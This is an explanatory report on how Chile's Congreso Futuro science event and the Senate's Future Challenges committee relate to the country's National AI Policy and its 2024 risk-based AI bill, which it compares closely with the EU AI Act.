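# Congreso Futuro and Chile's national AI policy and AI bill

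## What Congreso Futuro is and how it is tied to the Senate

Congreso Futuro ("Future Congress") is a public science congress held each year, usually in January, in Santiago and other Chilean cities. Scientists, philosophers and other thinkers from Chile and abroad give talks to a general audience. The Senate started the event in 2011 with the Chilean Academy of Sciences and the government, and a Senate committee still helps to organise it. In this report, "the congress" means the science event and "parliament" means Chile's legislature, the National Congress.

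Chile also has a National AI Policy, a ten-year plan from 2021 that the government updated in 2024. Since May 2024 parliament has had a government bill to regulate AI. The Senate's Committee on Future Challenges, Science, Technology and Innovation (the Future Challenges committee) is behind the congress. It commissioned a 2019 report calling for a national AI strategy, later ran a working group on AI legislation, and now has the government's bill before it. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether the congress, a week of public talks, influenced Chilean law. The answer requires separating the congress from the committee, because senators have legislative powers that the speakers lack.

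### From a bicentenary event to a yearly fixture

The first congress opened on 30 November 2011. Guido Girardi, a physician who was then president of the Senate, gave the opening address with Patricio Melero, president of the Chamber of Deputies. The programme, Senado de Chile's *Congreso del Futuro* (2011), lists them first among seventeen organisers, and most of the others were scientists and academics. The Senate held the event with the Academy and the government to mark the bicentenary of the republic, according to Senado de Chile's *Informe Final Congreso del Futuro 2016* (2016).

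Sources differ on whether Girardi founded Congreso Futuro or co-founded it. Marca Chile's *Guido Girardi* (2026), an interview by the country's nation-branding body, calls him the "founder", while Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Congreso Futuro lanza nuevo libro sobre el futuro de la niñez* (2024) calls him the "cofundador". "Co-founder" fits the 2011 programme better. He has been the event's most constant figure, first as Senate president, then as chair of the committee, and now, after leaving the Senate, as executive vice-president of the foundation that helps run it.

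The Senate put attendance at about 1,200 in 2011 and 5,500 in 2016. Marca Chile reports more than 65,000 people and 120 speakers, including three Nobel laureates, for the 2026 edition, though its attendance figure may not cover the same kinds of venue as the Senate's. The next edition will run from 11 to 16 January 2027 in Santiago's Estación Mapocho cultural centre and in the regional capitals, with more than 130 speakers, according to Cooperativa's *Congreso Futuro 2027 tendrá más de 130 expositores* (2026).

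Each day has a theme, which the organisers divide into blocks of talks. The 2026 programme (Congreso Futuro, 2026) opened with a day on ideas and rights, and its first block was titled "Rights that make us human". Attendees listen to the talks and ask questions, but there is no vote at the end.

AI has been on the programme from the start, though its share has varied widely. In 2011 it shared one of eight sessions with neuroscience. In 2016 three speakers discussed whether AI leads to superintelligence, and one of them, the neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis, said that no digital machine would surpass people. By 2024 AI was the main theme, and the organisers called that year's edition "¿IAhora qué hacemos?", a pun that adds IA, the Spanish abbreviation for AI, to the Spanish for "So what do we do now?" Girardi presented the programme for the foundation and Senator Ximena Rincón for the committee,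 according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Autoridades y expositores compartieron las primicias de Congreso Futuro 2024* (2024).

Even then, AI was only part of the week's programme. In the northern city of Antofagasta, the committee, the foundation and a local university split the day equally between lithium and AI (Calama en Línea, 2024). Ramón López de Mántaras, a Spanish AI pioneer, argued that the systems of the time carried out tasks skilfully without understanding them. A neuroscientist discussed people's tendency to see themselves in machines, and a marketing scholar discussed the personal data that shoppers give away almost without noticing. The talks were public education, and in that account none of the three speakers proposed a rule for AI.

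### Who sits where, and who pays

According to the Senate, the success of the first edition of Congreso Futuro led it to set up the permanent Future Challenges committee in 2012. In that sense, all of the committee's work on AI stems from Congreso Futuro. But this influence is very indirect, and it doesn't show where any particular article of a policy or bill came from.

Five senators sit on the committee, and they can propose bills, file amendments and vote. In 2024, the year of the AI bill, the members were Juan Antonio Coloma (chair), Francisco Chahuán, Ximena Rincón, Luciano Cruz-Coke and Alfonso de Urresti, according to Comisión Desafíos del Futuro's *Gobernanza Anticipatoria* (2024). Girardi was no longer a member.

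The Senate created the Consejo del Futuro ("Council of the Future") alongside the committee to bring legislators and researchers together, advise on new and existing laws, and support events. The committee's books list the council's members, eight in 2022 and seven in 2024, among the support staff. They can advise on legislation but cannot vote on it.

The Fundación Encuentros del Futuro is outside parliament and has no legislative powers, but it is well connected in science and higher education. Its advisory council, as listed in the Comisión Desafíos del Futuro's *Chile tiene Futuro desde sus Territorios* (2022), included the president of the Academy of Sciences, the head of the state research agency and more than thirty university rectors.

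Congreso Futuro cannot propose, amend or vote on anything. Sources differ on how it relates to these bodies. *Charlas Futuristas* (2020), a Congreso Futuro statement about the children's edition, describes the Senate committee as the organiser, working "through" Congreso Futuro. A 2024 Radio Nuevo Mundo report on a policy book about childhood instead lists Congreso Futuro as a separate partner, alongside the committee, the foundation and the Library of Congress. Anyone who credits "Congreso Futuro" with a policy may therefore mean the talks, the senators, the foundation or all of them.

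Public money reaches the event through the Senate. The 2026 budget bill set aside 307 million pesos (roughly US$300,000) for a Senate programme called "Consejo de Futuro", whose stated purpose is to spread knowledge by gathering "the most brilliant minds in the world" in Chile. This is less than 0.2% of parliament's budget, according to *Contenido Proyecto de Ley de Presupuestos año 2026*, a summary by Dipres, the government's budget office. The amount seems small for an event with 120 speakers and activities around the country, so presumably the universities, the foundation and sponsors cover much of the rest. A private educational foundation, for example, sponsored the 2016 edition.

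### How a bill moves through parliament

A Chilean bill begins either as a message from the President or as a motion signed by up to ten deputies or five senators. Only the President can propose bills that involve public spending. This restriction matters for technology policy because a new regulator or training programme costs money.

The bill goes first to one chamber, where a committee studies it and reports to the full chamber. The chamber then votes "in general" on whether to legislate on the subject, without settling the wording. Legislators or the President can then propose amendments (*indicaciones*), and the chamber votes on the articles one by one. The second chamber repeats the process. If it changes the text, the bill returns to the first chamber, and a joint committee of both chambers tries to settle any remaining disagreements.

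An amendment can change a single word or replace the entire content of a bill. One that replaces the entire content is called a substitute text (*indicación sustitutiva*). The bill keeps its number and its place in the procedure, but the articles are new. The constitution requires amendments to relate directly to the bill's central ideas, so a substitute text cannot change the bill's subject.

### From a talk to a legal text

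Felipe Rivera, an adviser at the Library of Congress, wrote the fullest description of how the committee turns science into law, as a chapter of its 2022 book. He was describing a body that his own institution serves, and his model is tidier than practice is likely to be. Still, it shows where the decisions fall:

1. A topic catches the senators' attention. It may come from a formal request, a press story, a seminar or a speaker at the congress. Traffic also runs the other way, since the committee's topics often end in invitations to speak.
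2. The senators judge how deep the effects will go and how soon they will arrive. Rivera puts AI in his highest category, "structural change", beside the climate crisis.
3. They call in experts and decide what the work should produce: a bill, a national plan or a study of future scenarios.
4. The experts, usually under one coordinator, define the problem and review what other countries have done, while legal specialists supply the principles and the wording. For a bill, an expert or a small group generally writes the first draft.
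5. The senators debate the result. The experts may speak but not vote. A bill then enters the ordinary procedure, whereas a plan or study binds nobody.

Senators cannot propose spending, so they lobby the government by publishing a national plan and hoping that a ministry picks it up. Judging by the contents page of the Comisión Desafíos del Futuro book, three of fifteen expert groups from 2018 to 2022 ended in bills and five, including the one on AI, ended in proposals for national strategies.

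Rivera also notes that the committee mostly chooses its own subjects, while other committees work mainly on bills from the government. The AI bill, however, came from the government, so the senators received a finished text instead of commissioning one.

The committee, the congress and the foundation jointly set up the 2025 working group on the future of work. More than 200 people from universities, public bodies, companies and civil society took part, but the work has not led to a law. Pablo Egaña coordinated four subgroups, which covered the labour market; AI; new forms of employment and social protection; and workers' representation. The group also joined Proyecta Chile 2050, a wider planning project whose leaders included two university rectors and Girardi, according to CRUCH's *Congreso Futuro y academia convocan a actores del mundo político* (2024).

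The group's summary, published by Proyecta Chile 2050, estimates that 46% of Chilean jobs face a high or medium risk of automation. The group recommended mass training in generative AI, with priority for the public-sector occupations that stand to gain most from it, and a national strategy for AI that complements human work. It also wanted employers to assess the impact of algorithmic systems before using them to manage staff, and wanted the law to guarantee that no worker is subordinate to an AI system. Several of these proposals would need a statute, but the summary is not a draft bill. According to the summary, a fuller strategy document will follow, so the group is at the fourth step, on the branch that leads to a plan.

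Another group got closer to legislation. In June 2022 Chahuán, then chair of the committee, asked the Library of Congress to study France Stratégie, the French government's planning body. A panel led by the former minister Sergio Bitar then heard from Chile's living former presidents, among others, and drafted a bill for an "Agency for the Strategic Future". The senators still needed the President to propose it because a new agency costs money.

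### The neurorights reform

The best-documented example of Congreso Futuro influencing Chilean law is the 2021 constitutional amendment that protects brain activity as part of the right to physical and psychological integrity. Girardi told Marca Chile that the country's lead on these "neurorights" is "a direct result of Congreso Futuro", where the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste had warned about devices that could read and manipulate the mind.

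Much of this can be confirmed. Yuste, a professor at Columbia University and a leading figure in the BRAIN Initiative, the American brain-research programme, spoke at the congress in January 2016. The next year, he and colleagues called in *Nature* for international protection of mental privacy, identity and free will. He joined the committee's international advisory council, and the committee worked with a panel of neuroscientists, technology developers and university researchers. All five senators on the committee then signed a motion, bill 13.828-19, to regulate neurotechnology in detail alongside the constitutional reform. The reform passed, but the bill was still in parliament in mid-2024.

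Yuste's 2016 talk is weak evidence that the congress led to the reform. In the Senado de Chile report, he discusses mapping neurons and treating diseases such as schizophrenia, but not rights, though he may well have raised them on another occasion. When the committee set out the five rights it wanted to protect, it cited a 2019 notice about Yuste on a university law faculty's website. In their preface to the committee's 2024 book, Rincón and Coloma present the reform as an example of the committee's own work. The congress probably helped bring Yuste and the senators together, but the drafting happened elsewhere.

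### Three kinds of evidence

It is also hard to tell how much credit Congreso Futuro deserves for Chile's AI policy. The evidence is strongest when the people who drafted a policy or bill name Congreso Futuro as a source, especially if they point to a particular talk or proposal. A later claim by an organiser, like Girardi's about neurorights, is weaker evidence.

More often a document names the Future Challenges committee. Such a mention is good evidence of the Senate's influence and may reflect months of work by invited experts. It is evidence of Congreso Futuro's influence only if something else connects the committee's work to what happened on stage at the event.

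The weakest evidence is an overlap of people or themes. The 2024 congress had AI as its theme four months before the government sent its AI bill to parliament, but by then AI was a theme nearly everywhere. A more interesting overlap is Aisén Etcheverry, who sat on the foundation's advisory council in 2022 as head of the state research agency and was science minister when the government filed the bill. She clearly knew the people around the congress, but that does not show where her ministry got the bill's articles.

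## The national AI policy, its 2024 update and the UNESCO summit

The Science Ministry wrote the National AI Policy, but the Future Challenges committee was working on the same subject in 2019 and finished its own report two years before the policy came out. If the congress influenced the policy at all, it most likely did so through that report.

### The Senate's 2019 report

Five senators initiated the Chilean Senate's *Inteligencia Artificial para Chile* (2019), subtitled "The urgency of developing a strategy". They were Girardi, who then chaired the committee, Chahuán, Coloma, Carolina Goic and de Urresti. The senators wanted to hear about advances in research, which led to the creation of a technical group of twelve academics in March 2019. José Rodríguez, an electrical engineer at Universidad Andrés Bello and winner of the national prize for applied science, coordinated the group. Most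 of the other members were computer scientists or engineers, but the group also included a neuroscientist and a philosopher.

Amélie Kim Cheang, executive secretary of the Consejo del Futuro, coordinated the Senate's staff, who included two of the council's advisers. The Library of Congress supplied researchers, including Felipe Rivera, who later described the committee's working method. The people who ran the project probably knew Congreso Futuro and its speakers well through the council, but this is only an overlap of staff.

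The group studied the AI strategies of eight countries and the principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies that includes Chile. It then presented a draft at wider meetings, starting on 25 July 2019. At the first, participants disagreed about the strategy's main focus. A later meeting on AI's effects included the copper workers' federation and the state training service. Participants there recommended a survey of Chilean employment to prepare for job losses.

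According to the report, Chile had too few specialists and no shared computing infrastructure. Schools offered scattered programming courses, mostly run by non-governmental organisations. Chile's way of evaluating research also held the field back, because AI researchers publish mainly at leading conferences rather than in journals. The group also listed six social risks, including biased data, opaque systems, automated decisions about people, and a growing gap between those who generate data and the few who control it.

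The report makes a case for having a strategy, but its proposals are mostly about how to write one and leave most of the content for later. The group wanted a formal government body to run the project, with six weeks for a national consultation and two more to analyse the answers using AI. The drafters would then propose key actions with estimated budgets and present the result at a seminar.

Girardi and about twenty scientists handed the report to President Sebastián Piñera in September 2019. About a hundred experts had worked on the report for seven months, according to *Comisión Futuro propone estrategia de inteligencia artificial para Chile*, a notice from AC3E, an engineering research centre with three members in the group. The hundred presumably include everyone who came to the wider meetings.

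### How the ministry made the 2021 policy

According to Ministerio de Ciencia's *Consulta Pública de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021), Piñera ordered a national AI strategy in August 2019. He received the senators' report a month later, so the finished report cannot have prompted the order. In the first half of that year, the Science Ministry and two other ministries had already compared foreign AI strategies and found more than thirty AI projects in Chile's public services. Andrea Rodríguez, a computer scientist who advised the ministry on the policy, still names the committee's diagnosis among the government's motives, and the government may well have known what the senators were preparing.

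According to the decree that adopted the policy, *Aprueba Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (Diario Oficial, 2021), the ministries diagnosed the need for a policy and the committee "complemented" their work by agreeing. But the decree also records one concrete effect of the Senate report: two academics who had led its drafting joined the expert panel of twelve that the ministry set up in September 2019. This is the best evidence that the committee influenced the 2021 policy, since it comes from the government and describes a specific step.

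The ministry then published a tentative table of contents and asked for contributions, and more than 1,300 people responded. It held 69 regional meetings with about 400 participants, and citizens and organisations arranged another 70 meetings themselves. Fifteen webinars drew more than 5,300 people. Between December 2020 and January 2021, 209 individuals and organisations commented on a full draft. Webinar audiences therefore make up most of the government's total of more than 8,000 participants, and the 209 who commented on the draft are a better measure of how many examined it closely.

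The decree dates from 20 September 2021. Science minister Andrés Couve presented the policy at an observatory in Santiago the following month, with senators from the committee present, according to the local newspaper Semanario Local. It has three pillars:

- Enabling factors are the talent, technological infrastructure and data that AI depends on. The decree cites an estimated shortfall of 65,000 digital professionals a year.
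- Development and adoption covers research, technology transfer, new companies and the use of AI in public services.
- Ethics, legal and regulatory aspects, and socioeconomic effects takes in privacy, consumer protection, intellectual property, cybersecurity, work and gender.

The aim was for Chile to pass the OECD average on various AI indicators and lead Latin America within the decade. An accompanying action plan contained 70 priority actions and 185 initiatives, with 26 billion pesos of public investment (about US$32 million at the time). Juan Velásquez, an engineer on the expert panel, was dissatisfied with the arrangements for carrying it out. He told El Mercurio that the work would come to nothing without an assigned budget and someone to lead it, preferably the President (*Chile da a conocer su primera política de Inteligencia Artificial*, 2021).

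### The two groups and the two texts

Velásquez had also belonged to the Senate's technical group. The membership list in the Ministerio de Ciencia's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2023), an edition of the 2021 policy, shows four such overlaps.

| Where they served | Members |
|---|---|
| Both groups | Néstor Becerra, José Rodríguez, Álvaro Soto, Juan Velásquez |
| Senate technical group only | John Atkinson, Carlos Castro, María-José Escobar, Carlos Hernández, Pedro Maldonado, Mario Ponce, Nayat Sánchez, Wolfhart Totschnig |
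| Ministry expert panel only | Marcelo Arenas, Raphael Bergoeing, Alberto Cerda, Aisén Etcheverry, María Paz Hermosilla, César Hidalgo, María Pérez, Andrea Rodríguez |

The decree attributes only two of the four appointments to the Senate report, without naming them. José Rodríguez, as coordinator, is presumably one. The ministry may have chosen the other two independently, since Chile has few senior AI researchers. It also wanted a different mix of people. Its panel had two economists, a law professor and the head of a public-sector innovation lab, but neither the neuroscientist nor the philosopher from the Senate group.

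The two texts also have similar structures. The Senate group divided the subject into science and technology, the development of applications, and AI's impact on democracy, law and work, which is close to the policy's three pillars. However, the ministry took its structure from a comparison of other countries' strategies, the Senate group had made its own comparison, and both used the OECD's principles. The two groups could easily have arrived at similar outlines independently.

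The government followed much of the procedure the senators' group had asked for. A ministry ran the project, the public was consulted and a list of actions followed, though the work took two years. These steps are ordinary in making a national policy, so they are little evidence of the group's influence.

The complaint about research evaluation has a more specific match in the 2024 version of the policy, which proposes to align the accreditation of university programmes with international AI metrics and to attract AI conferences to Chile. Soto advised on the Senate report and on both versions of the policy, so he may have carried the point from one to the next, but almost any AI researcher in Chile could have raised it.

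### UNESCO's assessment and the Santiago summit

Gabriel Boric became president in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Etcheverry, a member of the 2021 expert panel, later became his science minister and reconvened her former colleagues, according to the news service Mediabanco. The government also turned to UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, which has a global recommendation on the ethics of AI and a method for assessing how ready a country is to follow it.

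This readiness assessment looks at a country's laws, institutions, skills, data and infrastructure. UNESCO carried it out in Chile between June and September 2023 and published the results in October. More than 300 people from government, universities, industry and civil society took part, in six workshops around the country and one national session online. Chile was the first Latin American country to complete it, according to *Traspaso de Gobierno 2022-2026*, the Ministerio de Ciencia's handover report to the next government. The ministry had previously relied on international rankings, which placed Chile well but showed little about what its public services could do.

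On 23 and 24 October 2023, Chile hosted the region's first ministerial summit on AI ethics, together with a wider forum. The government convened it with UNESCO and CAF, the development bank of Latin America and the Caribbean. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina* (2023) reports that Etcheverry led the meeting and the negotiations between countries. By the ministry's count, 24 countries took part and 20 of them signed the final text at La Moneda, the presidential palace, according to InvestChile's *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence*.

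The Cumbre Ministerial y de Altas Autoridades de América Latina y el Caribe's *Declaración de Santiago* (2023) promotes AI that respects human rights and reflects the region's cultures. CEDIA's *Declarations of Santiago* (2023), a summary from Ecuador's university research network, lists regulation, regional cooperation and the use of UNESCO's ethical guidelines among its themes. The summit's most concrete commitment was to set up a working group, led by Chile, to prepare an intergovernmental council on AI.

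The group has lasted, and the process has moved around the region:

- In August 2024 ministers from 17 countries and territories met in Cartagena, Colombia. Their declaration, published by Colombia's technology ministry, MinTIC (2024), stressed the importance of the process begun in Santiago.
- The second summit on AI ethics took place in Montevideo in October 2024. Its *Montevideo Declaration* (2024) called the Santiago meeting a milestone. Governments also confirmed the working group as permanent, approved a roadmap for 2024–2025 and agreed to hold a summit every year.
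- The third summit was due in the Dominican Republic in October 2025. The organisers postponed it to the first quarter of 2026, hoping for more senior attendance, and it finally took place in Santo Domingo on 25 and 26 June.

In Santo Domingo, governments adopted a roadmap for 2026–2027 and gave themselves twelve months to carry it out. The promised products include a regional group of specialists on AI and disinformation, an online course on gender and AI, and a standard for data infrastructure, according to the OECD's *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026). The governments also repeated earlier decisions to make the working group permanent and to meet yearly. The OECD's summary doesn't mention the intergovernmental council that the group was originally meant to prepare.

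The available evidence does not show that the congress had a role in any of this. The ministry's chapter on the regional group credits Chile's government, UNESCO and CAF, and mentions neither the congress nor the Future Challenges committee. Mediabanco reports that parliamentarians attended the opening of the Santiago forum, but their attendance is not evidence that the committee helped organise the forum or draft the declaration.

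### What the 2024 update changed

The updated policy drew on the readiness assessment, the summit, recommendations from the expert panel, and an online consultation between January and March 2024 in which 640 people gave their views on the third pillar. Boric and Etcheverry signed the decree on 11 April 2024. The government presented the new policy in May, with more than 100 actions promised for 2026, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con más de 100 acciones comprometidas para 2026, ministra de Ciencia presenta* (2024). The gazette, Diario Oficial, did not publish the decree until 28 January 2025, under the title *Aprueba actualización de la "Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial"* (2025).

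The 2024 update replaced the 2021 text but kept its 2031 horizon and its three pillars. The overall objective in 2021 was to put Chile at the forefront of AI and build up its capabilities. The new objective begins with the "ethical and responsible" development and use of AI, as part of a new model of growth. The first principle now has seven parts, including human oversight, privacy, explanations of how a system reached its results, and professional responsibility for the effects of its use.

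Most of the revision is in the third pillar, which the ministry renamed "Governance and ethics". The 2021 version had six topics: ethics, work, consumer relations, intellectual property, cybersecurity and gender. The new version has ten, starting with regulation and institutions. It adds headings for international cooperation, the environment, inclusion, children and cultural heritage, and no longer has one for consumer relations.

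The government committed to promoting a comprehensive legal framework for AI that respects fundamental rights. It also planned ethical and transparency requirements for public purchasing, and minimum standards on matters such as accountability and personal data. It promised guidelines for the state's own use of AI. The environmental topic covers both the use of AI against climate change and the energy that AI consumes. The update also proposes reviewing labour law and helping people plan their retraining.

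These are still aims, and the decree left the detailed measures to a later action plan. In its handover report, the ministry describes the old policy as mainly "enabling" and the new one as more balanced between technological development and the protection of rights. This is a departing government's view of its own work, but the ministry did issue AI guidelines for public services in 2024, and it extended its network of AI contacts to 18 ministries and services. A council of ministers for AI also met for the first time in 2025.

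The update is less convincing when it cites a regional index from CENIA, Chile's national AI centre, that ranks Chile first in Latin America. Ministerio de Ciencia's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) shows that Soto, CENIA's director, is also on the update's expert panel. The ranking may be right, but the government relied on a body close to the policy for evidence of the policy's success.

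### Who gets credit in the update decree

The 2021 decree gave the Senate report's title, described its delivery to Piñera and recorded that two of its drafters joined the expert panel. The 2024 text has only a clause about a 2019 diagnosis of the need for a policy, "backed" by the committee. It also mentions two other influences from the same year. The National Innovation Council, a government advisory body, proposed five areas for action, including talent, modernising the state and an ethical and regulatory framework. Chile also signed up to the OECD's recommendations on AI.

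A timeline in the decree omits the Senate report. For 2019 it lists the innovation council, the ministries' diagnosis and the OECD recommendations. The omission may not mean much, because the timeline also contains errors, such as dating the publication of the 2021 policy to 2022. Still, the Senate report was clearly one of several sources, and by 2024 the ministry no longer treated it as an important one.

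Congreso Futuro does not appear in the update decree or in the 2021 policy's account of how the ministry wrote it. The online consultation opened in January 2024, the same month that the congress took AI as its main theme, and some people may have attended the talks and then answered the questionnaire.

The other two mentions of the committee concern a more recent Senate working group on AI legislation. In 2024 the ministry reviewed that group's report and incorporated recommendations from it into the policy. The decree does not identify the passages that changed, so the size of the contribution is unclear, but the ministry acknowledged this report more directly than the 2019 one.

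## The 2024 AI bill: its sources and what it would require

President Boric sent the AI bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 7 May 2024, less than a month after he signed the updated policy. The opening message of Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Proyecto de ley de inteligencia artificial* (2024) lists the bill's sources as the Senate working group on AI legislation, UNESCO's work, the National AI Policy, a 2023 circular on AI in public services, a year of work in the Chamber and the experience of other countries. It does not list Congreso Futuro. The bill's articles draw more on the European Union's AI Act than on any Chilean source.

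### The deputies' motion of 2023

Eight deputies had filed their own motion on 24 April 2023, according to Facultad de Medicina UC's *Inteligencia Artificial* (2024). The preamble of Lagomarsino's *Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2023) names European regulation as the bill's basis. It describes that regulation as a law adopted in 2021, though the EU then had only a proposal from the European Commission, its executive. The deputies followed the proposal closely. They defined AI by the same list of techniques, from machine learning to Bayesian statistics, and banned social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or character) only where public authorities do it.

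They also added a licensing system that the European proposal did not have. Every developer, supplier and user of an AI system would need a certificate from a new national commission, which would have 60 days to answer. Certificates would last five years, and any substantial change to a system would require a new application. The motion defines a user as any person or organisation that uses an AI system, so on a literal reading a student would need a certificate to use a chatbot. Most breaches would carry a fine of 200 UTM, about US$14,000 at December 2026 rates. Developing, selling or using a banned system would carry a prison sentence of more than five years.

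The motion's one indirect connection with the congress is the 2021 constitutional amendment on brain activity. The motion names the amendment as a guiding principle, and Girardi credits the congress with it. The government's bill does not cite the amendment.

*Regulación de IA en Chile* (Álvarez and Mena, 2024), a study from the Universidad Católica's innovation centre, names Congreso Futuro and the Senate's discussion groups as places where Chileans debated AI, and presents the 2023 motion as an outcome of the wider debate. This is a plausible description of the public mood, but the study identifies no talk or speaker that influenced the deputies.

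### The hearings and the Senate working group

The Chamber's science committee heard from about 100 experts on the motion over eight months. The figure comes from ICARE's *Proyecto de Ley Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), the slides for a talk Etcheverry gave three weeks after the government filed its bill. One of the experts, Acuña (2023), a neural-network researcher at Universidad de Santiago, considered the aim of preventing and punishing harm one of the motion's strengths.

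The government's bill has neither the licensing system nor the prison sentences. The ministry names the hearings as a source for the bill, so they may well have contributed to these omissions, but it does not credit any particular change to them. Dropping the licences also brought the text closer to European law, which the ministry was studying anyway.

The Future Challenges committee convened the Senate's group, "Legislando sobre la Inteligencia Artificial" ("Legislating on Artificial Intelligence"), which met between September and November 2023. Accounts of its size differ. Álvarez and Mena count six subgroups and more than 70 participants, the minister's slides give five subgroups and more than 100 specialists, and the bill's message gives more than 120 professionals, including philosophers, journalists, sociologists and engineers. The larger totals may include people who came to only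 some of the meetings.

The meetings took place between two January editions of the congress. Neither the bill's message nor the minister's slides connect the group with the congress, and Álvarez and Mena mention the two separately. On this evidence, the committee deserves the credit.

Two of the six subgroups were technical and started from European law. The other four covered broader subjects. The table lists each subgroup's subject with the most closely related provisions of the bill.

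| Senate subgroup | Nearest provisions in the bill |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable-risk and high-risk systems | Articles 6–10: bans, and duties on high-risk systems |
| Generative AI and limited-risk systems | Articles 11–12: telling people that they are dealing with a machine |
| Algorithmic bias | Articles 4 and 8: non-discrimination and the handling of training data |
| AI and public policy | Articles 14–19: an advisory council and a supervisor |
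| Talent and the AI industry | Articles 20–22: test environments and help for small firms |
| The future of AI | Article 15: an update of the list of high-risk uses at least every two years |

The match is closest in the first row, but it is weak evidence of the Senate's influence because the subgroup and the ministry both worked from European categories. The second row is more informative because the Senate's discussions included generative AI, yet the bill contains no duties written specifically for it.

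The influence of UNESCO and the OECD is easier to trace. The bill takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD's 2023 wording, which covers machines that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. According to the message, UNESCO's readiness assessment showed the need for both new regulation and the policy update.

### What the bill would require

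The bill has 31 permanent articles. It covers companies and public bodies that supply or use AI systems in Chile, along with importers and distributors. It also covers foreign suppliers and users when a system's output is used in Chile. The bill exempts purely private use, research before a product reaches the market, most open-source components, and defence systems that the Defence Ministry puts on a confidential list.

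Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos, gobierno presenta proyecto de ley* (2024) illustrates the risk-based approach by contrasting an algorithm meant to influence emotions with one that recommends music. The bill sorts uses of AI into four levels:

- **Unacceptable risk** covers uses incompatible with fundamental rights, which the bill bans.
- **High risk** covers uses with a significant risk of harm to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment or consumers. They are legal if they meet a set of duties.
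- **Limited risk** covers uses that could mislead people in a minor way, such as an ordinary customer-service chatbot. People must know that they are dealing with a machine.
- **No evident risk** covers everything else. Only the bill's general principles apply, and breaking them carries no fine.

Article 6 contains seven bans:

1. subliminal manipulation that damages someone's health;
2. exploiting a person's vulnerabilities to change their behaviour harmfully, a ban that extends to systems that harm people's honour or sexual development, especially children's;
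3. sorting people by sensitive biometric data in a way that leads to harmful or discriminatory treatment;
4. social scoring with the same effects;
5. live identification of people from video in public places, with an exception for the police and prosecutors;
6. building facial-recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
7. inferring people's emotions in criminal justice, border control, workplaces and schools.

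A high-risk system must meet seven sets of rules under article 8. Its operators have to assess risks throughout its life, manage the training data suitably, write clear technical documentation and keep automatic records of events. The system must also be transparent enough for users to interpret its results, allow supervision by trained people, and be accurate and secure. The rules can be lighter for small firms. If a system does not meet these rules, the operator must immediately disable it, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

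The bill does not specify which systems are high-risk. The Science Ministry would list them in a regulation, after a proposal from a new advisory council. The minister or a delegate would chair the council, and the other 15 members would be eight government representatives, three academics, two people from the technology industry and two from civil society. The minister would also appoint the seven non-government members. The council can bring in expertise, but the government would hold a majority of its seats and make the final decision on the list.

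The data protection agency, which did not yet exist when the government filed the bill, would enforce the law. In its message, the government justified this choice by arguing that every AI system runs on data. The agency could demand information, summon company staff, rule on complaints and impose fines. Anyone could report a serious incident to the agency, such as a death or a violation of fundamental rights. The operator would have to notify the people affected within 72 hours of learning of the incident.

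Public bodies could set up controlled test environments, often called sandboxes, where companies try out a system under supervision before launch. A company that followed the agreed plan in good faith would escape fines but would still have to pay for any harm. Small firms would get priority access and training.

Before the bill appeared, Álvarez and Mena held four discussion groups with 20 people from business, universities and government, as well as separate interviews. Participants considered test environments a key part of any regulation. The researchers later found that the bill broadly covered the main concerns. Some agreement is unsurprising, since those consulted included an AI adviser at the Science Ministry and the ministry's head of public policy. Other wishes went unmet: the study urged Chile to update its data protection law first, and some participants thought existing civil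 and criminal law could already deal with AI's harms.

### The fines

The maximum fine of 20,000 UTM was in article 25 of the original text, but it applies only to banned systems. The table converts each maximum fine at the December 2026 value of 72,802 pesos per UTM and about 1,030 pesos to the dollar.

| Breach | Maximum in UTM | In pesos | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a banned system into service, or using one | 20,000 | 1.46 billion | 1.4 million |
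| Breaking the article 8 rules for high-risk systems | 10,000 | 728 million | 710,000 |
| Failing to tell people that they are dealing with a machine | 5,000 | 364 million | 350,000 |

Because the UTM follows inflation, the amounts in pesos keep rising. In late October 2026 the unit was worth 72,151 pesos, according to BioBioChile's *La inteligencia artificial no espera a Chile* (2026), so the top fine has since grown by 13 million pesos. When setting a fine within each limit, the agency would consider the company's sales, the number of people affected, and what the company did to repair the damage.

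These sums are large for a small Chilean firm but not for a global technology company. The EU's maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. The Chilean ceiling does not rise with turnover, so it would deter the largest companies least.

The list of breaches also omits failing to withdraw a faulty high-risk system, to monitor a high-risk system after launch or to notify people of a serious incident. The bill imposes all three duties, but article 24 sets no fine for breaching them.

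### What came from Europe

The ministry's 2025 presentation, CCS's *Proyecto de Ley que regula el uso de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial*, lists European rules first among the bill's sources. The bill's seven rules for high-risk systems match articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act, in the same order. Seven of its eight general principles are the ones that an EU expert group proposed in 2019, also in the same order, and the updated National AI Policy contains them too. The ministry added the eighth, consumer protection, which nobody in Álvarez and Mena's study had raised as a concern.

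Some of the Chilean bill's wording is older than the final European law. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a negotiating draft that banned emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and schools. The draft also defined "significant risk" by severity, intensity, probability and duration, and allowed some otherwise banned techniques for therapy if the patient consented. The Chilean bill contains all of these provisions. The final EU Act limits the emotion recognition ban to workplaces and education, and drops the definition of significant risk. The deputies had copied the 2021 proposal, and the ministry seems to have worked partly from the 2023 draft, even though the European Parliament had approved the final text in March 2024.

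The bill is much shorter than the EU Act, partly because it leaves details to a later regulation. It also has no equivalent to several of the Act's safeguards. In the EU, suppliers must assess whether a high-risk system meets the rules before they sell it, and must register most such systems in a public database. Public bodies and some companies must also study a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. Without these requirements, a Chilean regulator would mostly learn of problems after launch.

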